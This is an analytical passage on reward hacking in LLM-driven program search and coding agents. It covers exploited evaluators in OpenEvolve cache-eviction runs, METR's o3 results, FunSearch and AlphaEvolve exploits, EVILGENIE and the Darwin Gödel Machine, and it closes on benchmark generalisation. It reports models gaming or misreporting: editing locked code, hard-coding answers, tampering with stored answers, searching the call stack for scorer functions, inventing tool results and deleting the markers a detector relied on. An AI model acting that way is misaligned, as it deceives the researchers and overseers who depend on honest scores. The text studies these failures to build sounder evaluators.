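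The team used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. Each candidate program scored every token and returned a list of the tokens to keep. The evaluator then ran the model with the reduced cache and measured its performance on RULER, a set of 13 tasks about finding and using information in long texts. In the final tests, the policy had to discard 88% of the cache, leaving about 490 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt.

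Discarding information usually lowers accuracy, so the easiest way to get a high score is to discard nothing. Programs could do this because the evaluator measured accuracy but did not enforce the memory budget.

In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 that the model reached with its full cache. The strongest existing method in the comparison scored 70.6. The result looked too good, so the team examined which tokens the programs kept and found that they kept all of them. The language model had left out the end of one line of code, the step that would have cut a sorted list to the permitted length. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but here the search selected the faulty program because the evaluator gave it the highest score of the run.

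Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step and tested both programs again. The programs' scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, so neither beat the strongest existing method. The team also changed the evaluator to check that a program returns exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. A program that breaks any of these rules counts as invalid and gets no quality score.

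In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues instead suggest giving invalid programs a reduced score rather than zero, because a broken program may contain a useful idea. That can work for a program that crashes, but a fixed penalty may be too small for an exploit. With a penalty of 20 points, the program that kept the whole cache would still have scored 75.6, more than the 68.2 it reached after the repair, and the search would have kept favoring it.

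The second failure came in a longer experiment. The team wrote a new starting program in which only the scoring formula was editable. They placed the function that picks which tokens to keep outside the editable region, and explained in a comment that the region's markers protected the rest of the code. They planned three runs of 1,500 iterations each, but only one finished. At iteration 1,264, its best program again matched the accuracy of the full cache. The language model had changed the function that was meant to be locked, removing the same step as before.

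OpenEvolve never enforced the boundaries of the region the language model was supposed to edit. The markers around the region were only comments in the file. The standard prompt did not explain them to the model, and the code that applies edits did not check whether an edit fell between them. The model was making small edits throughout, but this did not keep it inside the region. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would be enough to reject edits outside it. They also propose explaining the markers in the prompt and checking the output for programs that keep everything.

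The team traces both failures to the same unchecked output, so the evaluator used for the long run cannot have had a working length check either. A working check would have failed the program from that run even though the locked code had changed. A secure boundary would also have stopped it, but not the programs from the first two runs, where the token-picking function was open to editing.

The team reports the best program from iteration 1,073 as the result of the long run. It scored 90.7 when discarding 83% of the cache, close to the 91.2 of the team's own best policy, and it used the same three measures of a token's importance. This choice is reasonable because the later program did not compress anything, but it also meant picking a program from the middle of a single run after seeing how the run ended, so the team treats the result as suggestive. Besides producing a misleading score,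 the exploit displaced the valid program, and the search did not return to it.

The study's main result does not depend on these runs. The published policy came from a separate search of 25 iterations. The team had designed the starting program for that search after several earlier attempts, and it already scored about 91.2. Evolution adjusted two of the program's three weights and raised the score by about 0.2.

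### Agents with a view of the scoring code

Poudel and colleagues suggest that a language model with stronger reasoning would be more likely to respect a boundary that the software does not enforce, but they did not test this. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, give some reason to doubt it.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reports how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gamed its tasks when run as an agent rather than in an evolutionary search. An agent works on one task for a long time, running commands and editing files, and then submits a result. o3 gamed the task in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems such as making a kernel faster, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks.

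METR suspects that the difference is partly due to how much of the scoring function the model can see. On RE-Bench, the model can read all of it, while on HCAST it usually gets only a general description or an example. On the kernel task, one submission retrieved the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and also interfered with the measurement of its running time. The evaluator then recorded the kernel as correct and very fast, although it had not computed the answer itself.

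These rates do not apply to evolutionary search, because an agent can explore its surroundings and plan over many steps, whereas the language model in a program search usually returns one edit at a time. The two settings are still similar in one way. OpenEvolve's prompt includes the whole program file, even the code the model is not supposed to change, so the model in the cache experiment could see exactly how the program enforced the memory budget.

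### Which check was missing

In these cases, the evaluator failed in one of three ways: it did not enforce a condition on the output, it relied on code that the candidate program could change or bypass, or it measured the wrong quantity.

| What was missing | Task | What the high-scoring program did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the output | Balancing experts across GPUs | Gave zero weight to 97% of experts | Require a copy of every expert |
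| Condition on the output | Copying data between clouds | Left out part of the data | Restrict edits to the routing function |
| Condition on the output | Cache eviction, two short runs | Kept the whole cache | Check the number of tokens kept |
| Protected evaluator | Placing models on GPUs | Deleted the memory limit and caught the error | Keep the limit outside the editable region |
| Protected evaluator | Cache eviction, long run | Changed locked code | Reject edits outside the region (proposed) |
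| Protected evaluator | Improving a group of agents | Bypassed a stage of the evaluation | Combine several signals and adversarial tests (general advice) |
| Protected evaluator | AI CUDA Engineer | Avoided the correctness check | Build a stricter benchmark |
| Right quantity | Matrix task in KernelBench | Wrote zeros without multiplying | Remove the task |

A missing output condition is usually the easiest flaw to repair. Whoever writes the evaluator knows that all the data must arrive, but this seems too obvious to test. Once someone sees the exploit, a line or two of code is often enough to fix it. Some transaction schedulers exploited the same kind of gap by skipping most of the transactions, and Oved and colleagues had to exclude them from their comparison. Thinking of every condition in advance is harder. A load balancer that must copy every expert could still send no tokens to some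 of the copies, and that would need another check.

Extra conditions are of little use if a candidate can change or avoid the code that tests them, so the evaluator has to run separately from the candidate and keep its own copy of every limit and reference answer. Part of this is restricting edits, which would have protected the memory limit in the placement task. That restriction would not have prevented the flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer, where kernels avoided the check at runtime without editing the evaluation code.

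Mismeasurement is harder to notice, because the output is correct and every part of the evaluator works as written. Besides the task whose answer is always zero, Lange and colleagues cite a review in which METR found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. In some, the PyTorch version was needlessly slow, so almost any reasonable kernel would show a large speed-up. In others, the outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them. If an evaluator accepts differences of up to 0.01 and the correct values are all around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

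The way a program is timed can cause a similar problem. The CPU has to prepare and launch a kernel before the GPU can run it. Suppose the launch takes 10 microseconds and the kernel takes 2. Making the kernel twice as fast reduces the total from 12 microseconds to 11, an improvement of about 8%. Shortening the launch by 5 microseconds reduces the total to 7, though the calculation is no faster. The search will then favour changes to the launch, even if every candidate follows the rules. For this reason, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* counts only the time that the kernel spends on the GPU.

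The groups overlap. The program from the long cache run changed protected code, but it succeeded only because the evaluator also failed to check the length of the list. The METR submission on the kernel task used the evaluator's own answer and also distorted the measured time.

### How often it happens

METR's figures are unusual because they include the number of runs without gaming. Poudel and colleagues also give enough information to count such runs. In their first experiment, the best program was an exploit in two of four runs, and the only long run that finished also ended with one. But all five runs lacked the same check, so the result of three in five mostly reflects how easily the search finds one particular flaw when nothing blocks it, and it cannot be used to estimate the rate for other evaluators.

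Most of the other reports describe exploits without saying how common they were. Cheng and colleagues describe several in ten tasks but do not say how many candidates or runs contained one. Sakana AI admitted to exploits in some kernels but gave no rate. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 shows how much flawed tasks inflated an average speed-up, but it does not show how many kernels exploited the flaws.

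Even with complete records, a count of gamed programs would depend on how inherited exploits are counted. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* labels original and inherited gaming separately, because once an agent had gamed a task, its later attempts tended to inherit the same exploit. The distinction matters more in evolutionary search, which copies successful code on purpose. If one exploit appears early in a run of 500 candidates and 200 descendants keep it, about 40% of the candidates contain gaming, although the search found only one flaw.

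The share of candidates that exploit the evaluator can also be a poor guide to the risk, because a search reports only its highest-scoring program. Even at METR's lower rate of 0.7%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one exploit, and if an exploit scored highest, the search would return it as the result.

The published cases are probably not a fair sample of such exploits. People look at the code when a result shows a speed-up of 100 times, a saving of 90%, or a compressed cache that works as well as a full one. An exploit that made a kernel appear 3% faster would look like normal progress, and researchers might never investigate it.

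## Why strict evaluators limited gaming, and how far

A search returns only its best-scoring program, so a very rare exploit can decide the result. Suppose that a share q of all candidates are exploits, and that every exploit outscores every honest candidate. The best of N candidates is then an exploit unless all N are honest, so the probability of ending up with one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, a search of 1,000 candidates ends with an exploit 63% of the time, and a search of 10,000 does so more than 99.9% of the time. A long enough search will almost certainly find even a rare flaw, but if the evaluator has no flaw to exploit, the probability stays at 0 however many candidates are searched.

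FunSearch needs about a million candidates, so keeping P below 5% means that no more than one candidate in about 20 million can be an exploit. An evaluator that is merely hard to fool is unlikely to achieve that. But q also depends on the language model. A flaw does no damage if the model never writes the code that exploits it, so a run without exploits doesn't prove that the evaluator is sound.

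The formula assumes independent draws, as in repeated sampling, whereas evolved candidates descend from one another. If an exploit needs two changes, and the model makes each in one candidate out of 1,000, independent sampling produces both together once in a million candidates. A search of 10,000 then has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit. If the first change alone raises the score, and the search builds every later candidate on it, the chance rises above 99.9%. If the first change alone doesn't raise the score, inheritance can make the exploit harder to find, because candidates that resemble their parents explore less than independent ones would. Neither effect matters when the evaluator is sound, because there is no exploit to find.

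### Errors in every score

Scores can also be wrong without any exploit. A simulator, for example, may rate every candidate a little too high or too low. A simple model of this is

score = value + error,

where value is what the user wants. Let value and error be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 on average, of which only about 2.3 is real value. The rest is error, because picking the top score favours lucky candidates as much as good ones. With an error-free evaluator, the best of 1,000 would have a value of about 3.2.

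The share of the winning score that comes from value rather than error is the variance of the value divided by the variance of the score. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, 99% of the winning score comes from value. If it has a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 10.2, but its value is about 1.

More search still helps in this model. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a value of about 3.4, so the score exaggerates a real gain. Scoring the winner again with a fresh error would reveal the exaggeration, since the second score would average 3.4. A held-out set is used for this reason, but it works only if the error changes between tests. It can't reveal a mistake in the scoring rule, because that mistake is the same in both tests.

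Very large errors almost never happen under a normal distribution. They are rare but do occur under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is then typically between 30 and 40, while the best value is still about 3. The winning candidate ranks first almost entirely because of its error, and its value is close to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

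Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They study how the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, when the error is independent of the value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, this average falls back towards the average of all candidates. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal errors, the average grows without limit, provided that value itself has no upper limit.

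Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two reward models, which are neural networks trained to rate text, and found them consistent with light tails. A program that runs inside an evaluator can produce much larger errors. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran searches for ways to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1, with the sum of the radii as the score. In some searches, the top score was above ten billion, although the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

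A cap on the score is an easy remedy here. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every result that scored above 3 when they reported those searches. But the best known packing scores about 2.636, so an exploit that scored 2.7 would fall below the cap and look like a new record.

The proofs for light tails also require the error to be independent of the value, which it usually isn't with exploits. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator scores candidates exactly unless their value is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with mean zero. At a high threshold, nearly all the candidates that pass are these mediocre ones with lucky errors, so the average value of those that pass stays below 1. (The paper says this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but in the example it approaches 1.) The cache policy that kept every token is similar, since it scored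 well because it did none of the work.

### The exploits behind the published results

Alex Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, considers reward hacking particularly likely when a language model writes code and the evaluator judges that code by running it. The best-known results of both systems have held up, but his account, published in *AI Finds A Way*, suggests that exploits were not rare in these searches.

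He lists exploits that the team saw over time. Evolved functions altered their own inputs or global variables, and guessed the names of functions in imported libraries. Some returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected real ones. If a score rewards a small sum of squares, real numbers cannot get below 0, but i squared is −1, so a list of 100 copies of i would score −100. Others returned a list of identical vectors, which the scoring code was not written to handle. One function found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. The cap set evaluator has no stored answer, so this must have happened on another task.

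Unreported failures therefore partly explain why little gaming was reported. This list appeared in 2026, more than two years after FunSearch's results. Novikov gives no counts or dates, so readers cannot tell whether such exploits turned up every day or a few times a year.

His account also suggests that repairs mattered, since the developers noticed these exploits and the published results do not depend on them. Among other teams, Bérczi closed loopholes between runs, Georgiev and colleagues changed the score for Erdős's polygon problem, and Poudel and colleagues treat each exploit as a sign that the evaluator lacks a condition. Repair is the usual way to make an evaluator's checks sound, but it removes the common flaws first. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw, the flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in a trial run of 1,000 candidates and a more than 99.9% chance in a run of a million.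 An evaluator that seems repaired after several short runs can therefore still fail in a long one.

### Sound checks and small editable regions

The strongest evidence that sound checking limits gaming comes from comparing problems on which the same system used different evaluators. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithms passed an exact test, but when a similar search used approximate tests, it quickly found the exploits that Tao describes. This is not a controlled experiment, because the problems differ, but some of the repairs come close to one because they changed only the evaluator. For instance, once the evaluator required a copy of every expert, the load balancer that ignored most experts no longer counted as a solution, and the search then found a useful program.

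A small editable region is a less convincing explanation for why gaming was limited. It worked in Google's scheduling and tiling searches because the surrounding code made every possible edit safe. FunSearch also let the model write only one short function, but an evolved function still tampered with the stored answer. Restricting which text the model can edit does not restrict what the resulting program can access when it runs.

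*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an example of gaming in CloudCast, a task about moving data cheaply between clouds. The language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was supposed to write an algorithm that used only the information provided. One program instead searched the call stack, the list of functions currently running, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use those functions, which would not be available outside the test, to score several plans and pick the best.

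The researchers found these exploits by reading programs. Legitimate programs scored about 0.01 at most, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the team discarded every program above that threshold. Unlike circle packing, this task has no calculated maximum score, so the filter would also discard a genuine breakthrough.

Running the candidate separately from the evaluator would block both the call-stack search and the tampering with the stored answer. Agents with tools need even stronger isolation. METR reported in August 2026 that such agents had attacked outside systems, apparently mainly to learn how their scorer worked. Cheng and colleagues found more gaming when the model could rewrite whole files, so the size of the editable region probably affects how often exploits appear, but restricting it cannot reduce q to zero on its own.

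### Measuring the right thing, but not everything

Direct measurement, such as timing Google's matrix kernel on real chips, removes one source of error. But the AI CUDA Engineer also timed its kernels on real chips, and some of those kernels avoided the correctness check. Measuring speed directly is useful only if something else ensures that the program performs the required computation.

It also leaves out whatever nobody measured. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for computer systems, using 30 evolved programs that covered five systems tasks, three search systems and two language models. Its tool, also called AIChilles, looks for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written one it replaced.

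The tool first extracts the adjustable features of a task, such as the number of GPUs, from the evaluator, and a language-model agent works out which values are allowed. Separate agents then look for crashes or invalid results, longer running times, higher memory use and worse solutions. The tool runs both programs on each input and compares them. It found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 solution quality.

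One of the tasks was Prism, which decides which GPU should hold each language model. The human-written rule has 45 lines and places each model with a single pass over the GPUs. A version evolved by OpenEvolve has 66 lines and rechecks all the other GPUs for every GPU it considers, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of GPUs. With 100 models and 50 GPUs, it takes about 250,000 steps instead of 5,000. The score measured only how evenly the models were spread, so the extra steps did not lower it. In a real system, a slow placement rule could leave models on the wrong GPUs after demand has changed.

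Not all of these weaknesses are gaming, since many of the programs did well at exactly what the evaluator measured. The definition of a worse solution is also strict, because the evolved program only has to do worse on a single input. By that standard, best fit and first fit each have a weakness relative to the other, since each packs some sequences better. Six such findings are not many for 30 programs.

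In the repair experiment, the language model still produced risky programs when the team told it in the prompt to avoid these weaknesses. When the team ran AIChilles during the search and penalised candidates with weaknesses, the final programs avoided them. However, the gains over the human-written programs shrank, and in some cases the best robust program scored close to the human one. Part of the original gain had therefore come from making programs worse in ways the evaluator did not measure.

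Human review may not fully explain the low number of reported exploits. An engineer can check Google's one-line scheduling formula in minutes, but few people would closely read the 456-line program that the search system Engram produced for Prism if its score looked normal. Review also usually takes place after the search, so it can keep an exploit out of a paper or a data centre but doesn't stop the search from using computation on descendants of that exploit.

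### Held-out tests and ambiguous tasks

Held-out tests are good at detecting programs that depend on particular test cases, but much less useful when the scoring rule itself is wrong. Poudel and colleagues scored their cache policies partly on a held-out portion of the benchmark, and the policy that kept every token did well there too, because keeping everything works on any text. Those scores also helped decide which programs the search kept, so the data was not strictly held out.

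Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well held-out tests detect gaming by coding agents in *EVILGENIE*. They gave agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the test script and most of the test cases. It could read and change all of these. The team held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

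Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these gamed the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Three were rules of thumb that happened to fit the visible tests, and the other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Another three rules of thumb, all from Anthropic's agent, passed all the visible and hidden tests because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

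The largest differences depended on the problem. For nine of the 154 problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one, the statement allows any pair (A, 1) for the input 1, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1), and nobody could deduce 20250126 from the problem.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
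|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22% |

The 44% rate is four of only nine ambiguous problems, so the exact rates are very uncertain, but the difference from the clear problems is still far too large to be chance. It is debatable whether hard-coding is wrong when the tests contradict the problem. Either way, an evaluator that rejects correct answers gives exploits an advantage, because programs that solve the problem as stated can no longer outscore them.

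Strictness therefore helps only if legitimate solutions can still pass. AlphaEvolve's rounding rejected some correct matrix multiplication algorithms, but enough others remained for the search to set records. If the evaluator had accepted only one set of weights, a program could have passed only by copying them. These agents were not running an evolutionary search, but selection would probably make the effect stronger, since a single program with hard-coded answers could outscore every legitimate program in the population.

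### Stronger models and a second agent

FunSearch and the first version of AlphaEvolve used models that are weak by current standards, but a lack of skill at finding flaws can be at most part of the reason gaming was limited. Novikov describes FunSearch's early models as very simple and still lists exploits, though some of them may date from later work. Poudel and colleagues' search found its exploits with a compressed version of a 35-billion-parameter model run on their own hardware. Gabor and colleagues mention an older case, GenProg, which evolved programs without a language model. Asked to produce a program that sorts a list, GenProg found one that returned an empty list, because the test checked only that the output was in order.

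Weak searches can therefore find easy exploits, but stronger models may find more. Ishibashi and colleagues compared two OpenAI models in Vesper, their evolutionary search system. Vesper uses a coding agent to write each candidate, so the model can read files, run tests and fix mistakes before submitting. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper then removes suspected exploits from the pool of possible parents, so later candidates cannot inherit them.

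The team ran each version twice with 40 million tokens, with and without the second agent. In half the versions, agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The circle-packing results, with scores above 3 discarded, were as follows.

| Writing model | Database | Flagged as exploits | Candidates with / without detection | Best score with / without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 338 / 452 | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
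| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 568 / 742 | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 101 / 110 | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 87 / 90 | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |

The stronger model clearly produced more blatant exploits. The smaller number of candidates cannot explain the zeros, since a rate of 7.8% would have produced about eight exploits among 101 candidates. In the runs without detection, the stronger model also reached impossible scores above ten billion, both with and without the database, while the weaker one never exceeded 2.636.

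The benefit of the second agent is less clear. Once impossible scores are discarded, Ishibashi and colleagues' own figures for the stronger model show one tie and one loss for detection, although they write that it improved the results. The second agent also used enough tokens to reduce that model's number of candidates by about a quarter. The runs without detection still found excellent packings, even though Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit can take over the population and make further search meaningless. A more direct defence would have been to verify each packing where the candidate program couldn't interfere. For 26 circles, this takes only 26 checks that each circle lies inside the square and 325 checks that no two circles overlap.

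The second agent's error rate is unknown. It used the weaker model throughout, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report having people check its verdicts. It let through no impossible scores, so it caught the blatant cases, but it may have missed subtle ones or removed legitimate programs.

Gabor and colleagues checked their detectors by hand. The best language models made no mistakes on the clear problems, but across all problems, GPT-5 missed about one in six confirmed exploits. If 1% of candidates are exploits and a detector misses a sixth of them, a search of 1,000 candidates has an 81% chance of keeping at least one. The misses may not be random, since the search can keep building on whatever kind of exploit the detector overlooks.

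Other evidence on model strength is mixed. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across seven models, and among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed less. A stronger model can solve more problems honestly, so it may game harder ones instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6% of tasks, while a version trained further with reinforcement learning gamed 13.9%. This suggests that the type of training matters as well as general ability, but it is one comparison within one model family.

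### Experiments that could separate the explanations

On this evidence, sound checking is the main reason the best-known mathematical results contain no exploits. It is the only proposed explanation that holds for any number of candidates and any model. In the computing searches, safe designs, direct measurement and checks outside the search partly served the same purpose. Those searches did produce exploits, and repairs and human review help explain why so few reached publication. Weaker models probably produced fewer exploits, but how many fewer is unclear.

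Firmer conclusions would require experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Remove one condition from a sound evaluator | Exploits of that gap appear, and disappear when the condition returns |
| Small editable region | Keep the evaluator and open the whole file to editing | Gaming increases |
| Direct measurement | Replace a measured quantity with a simulated one | Scores rise more than the real quantity does |
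| Held-out tests | Choose winners with and without a held-out set | Winners chosen without one do worse on new cases |
| Human review | Have people read random high scorers as well as suspicious ones | They find exploits with ordinary scores |
| Repairs by hand | Rerun the search with the first version of the evaluator | The old exploits return |
| Weaker models | Rerun an old search with a current model | Exploits appear that the old model never found |
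| Unreported failures | Publish the logs of every run, including abandoned ones | The logs contain exploits missing from the papers |

For such experiments, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were and how the researchers decided what was an exploit. It also recommends closing the loophole and checking whether the behaviour persists. In evolutionary search, counts of exploits should also separate new ones from inherited ones.

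Some of this would be cheap to do, for example with FunSearch on the cap set problem. Rerunning the search with a current model, once with the exact check and once with a deliberate gap in it, would test the effects of sound checking and model strength together. If the current model exploits the gap sooner than the 2023 model but finds nothing to exploit in the exact check, then the strictness of the check matters more for limiting gaming than the older model's weakness.

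## When the score is a benchmark

An evaluator can check every pair of points in a cap set, but it cannot run a packing rule on every sequence of items that might arrive, so it has to use a sample. A benchmark is a fixed sample of test cases that represents an ability too broad to check completely, such as packing boxes well or fixing software bugs. Its score can be correct for every test case and still be a poor guide to that ability.

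A program can score well on a benchmark but do poorly in real use for three reasons. It may fit the particular test cases, for instance by storing their answers. It may do well on every case of the kind tested but fail on other kinds that occur in real use. Or it may exploit a flaw in the code that runs the test. New cases from the same source reveal the first problem, but only cases from a different source reveal the second. The third can go undetected in both tests, because the same flawed code usually scores the new cases.

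### Packing rules on unfamiliar items

FunSearch's packing experiments guarded well against the first problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 generated sequences of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and boxes of capacity 150. They tested it on four public sets, OR1 to OR4, which contain increasingly long sequences. They evolved another rule on five sequences of 5,000 items, with boxes of capacity 100. Those item sizes came from a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly bell-shaped, with most sizes near 40. The table shows how many more boxes each rule used than a lower bound on the optimum.

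| Test set | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The rules' lead over best fit grew on longer sequences, so they had not memorised their training sequences. But the item sizes in every row came from the same distribution as in training.

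In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested the rules on other distributions. They used 6,064 sequences from 12 datasets to compare five rules evolved with language models, three of them from FunSearch, with five hand-designed ones. Best fit ranked first overall and on all but two of the datasets. FunSearch's rule for the OR sets ranked second. Its Weibull rule ranked last, using on average 113% more boxes than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. But on new Weibull sequences like those in its training, the same rule again beat best fit. For 10,000 items, it used 0.37% more boxes than the lower bound, while best fit used 4.00% more.

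The team also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules, which changed the overall results by at most 2.5%. They suggest the rules are too specialised for any tuning to help. But they tuned on sequences like those used in training, so they did not test whether tuning for a new distribution would help.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules are so specialised. In the OR sequences, no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of less than 20 can never be filled. The evolved rule puts an item into a box if this leaves a gap of at most 7. Otherwise it chooses a box where the gap would be more than 21, opening a new one if necessary, so it never leaves a gap between 8 and 21.

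That strategy works well only if small items never arrive. Suppose every item has size 5. The rule puts 25 items into a box of capacity 150 and then stops, because a 26th would leave a gap of 20. Best fit puts in 30. For 600 items, the evolved rule needs 24 boxes, compared with 20 for best fit. The rule also needs a long sequence, so that later items can fill the boxes it has left open. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better on average even on the sizes the rule evolved for.

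Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for an acceptably small gap and one for a usefully large gap. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, it used 0.71% fewer boxes than FunSearch's rule on the OR distribution and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull distribution. They chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, so a tuned version is as specialised as FunSearch's rule, but it is easy to see how to adapt it. They concede that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them.

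Herrmann and Pallez also question how much people can learn from reading evolved code. The Weibull rule has only a few lines, but one of them subtracts the score of the previous box in the list from each box's score. They could explain the rule only by running experiments, which showed that it avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code.

These tests do not overturn FunSearch's measured result that its rules pack better than best fit on long sequences with the item sizes used in training. The broader claim that FunSearch found a more efficient heuristic for online bin packing holds only under those conditions. A warehouse manager with a different mix of items would do better with best fit, which requires no search.

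### Agents selected by their benchmark scores

A similar search can select whole coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and organises its work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved this code and left the model's weights unchanged. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

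It starts from one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The resulting agent enters the archive if it can still edit code. New agents first attempt 10 tasks, and only those that do well enough attempt more.

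Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported to open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The evolved features were sensible engineering choices. For example, one agent could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and others made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

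The Polyglot figures come from the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved agent 30.7%. The 50 tasks were not unusually easy for the starting agent, so the best agent's lower score on the full benchmark, 30.7% rather than 38.0%, is probably partly because the search selected for lucky results. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the best agent's rate on unseen tasks was probably slightly below 30.7%. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that helped to select the agent, and there is no similar correction for it.

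In another experiment, the score came from a detector the team had written. With very long inputs, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote what looked like a tool call and its result without using any tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had never run them. To catch this, the team had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The score was averaged over three tasks and could be at most 2.

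One agent scored 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing tool calls. The next best agent scored 1.67 by getting the model to invent fewer tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But hiding the code did not protect the detector, because the detector relied on a log that the agent produced. The team found the exploit by reading the code.

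### Training recipes and validation loss

Other searches select training recipes, which are the architecture, settings and code used to train a neural network. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits one training file and then trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. The evaluation code is in a separate file that the agent should not edit.

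Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to train this model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours. For that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, so the gain was partly due to his advice.

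*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the loop works because its signal is "scalar and unambiguous": the loss either went down or it did not. But a lower loss can be luck, since two training runs with equally good recipes rarely end with exactly the same loss. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any effect and that the loss varied randomly from run to run. The second run would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best so far a third of the time, and so on. The agent would therefore keep, on average,

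1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

useless changes. Twenty is far more than chance would explain, but a few of the 20 may still do nothing.

The larger model is a better test because the agent did not use it to decide which changes to keep. This test also measures something different, the time needed to reach a given level of performance. Karpathy applied the changes together, so the 11% does not show which of them helped.

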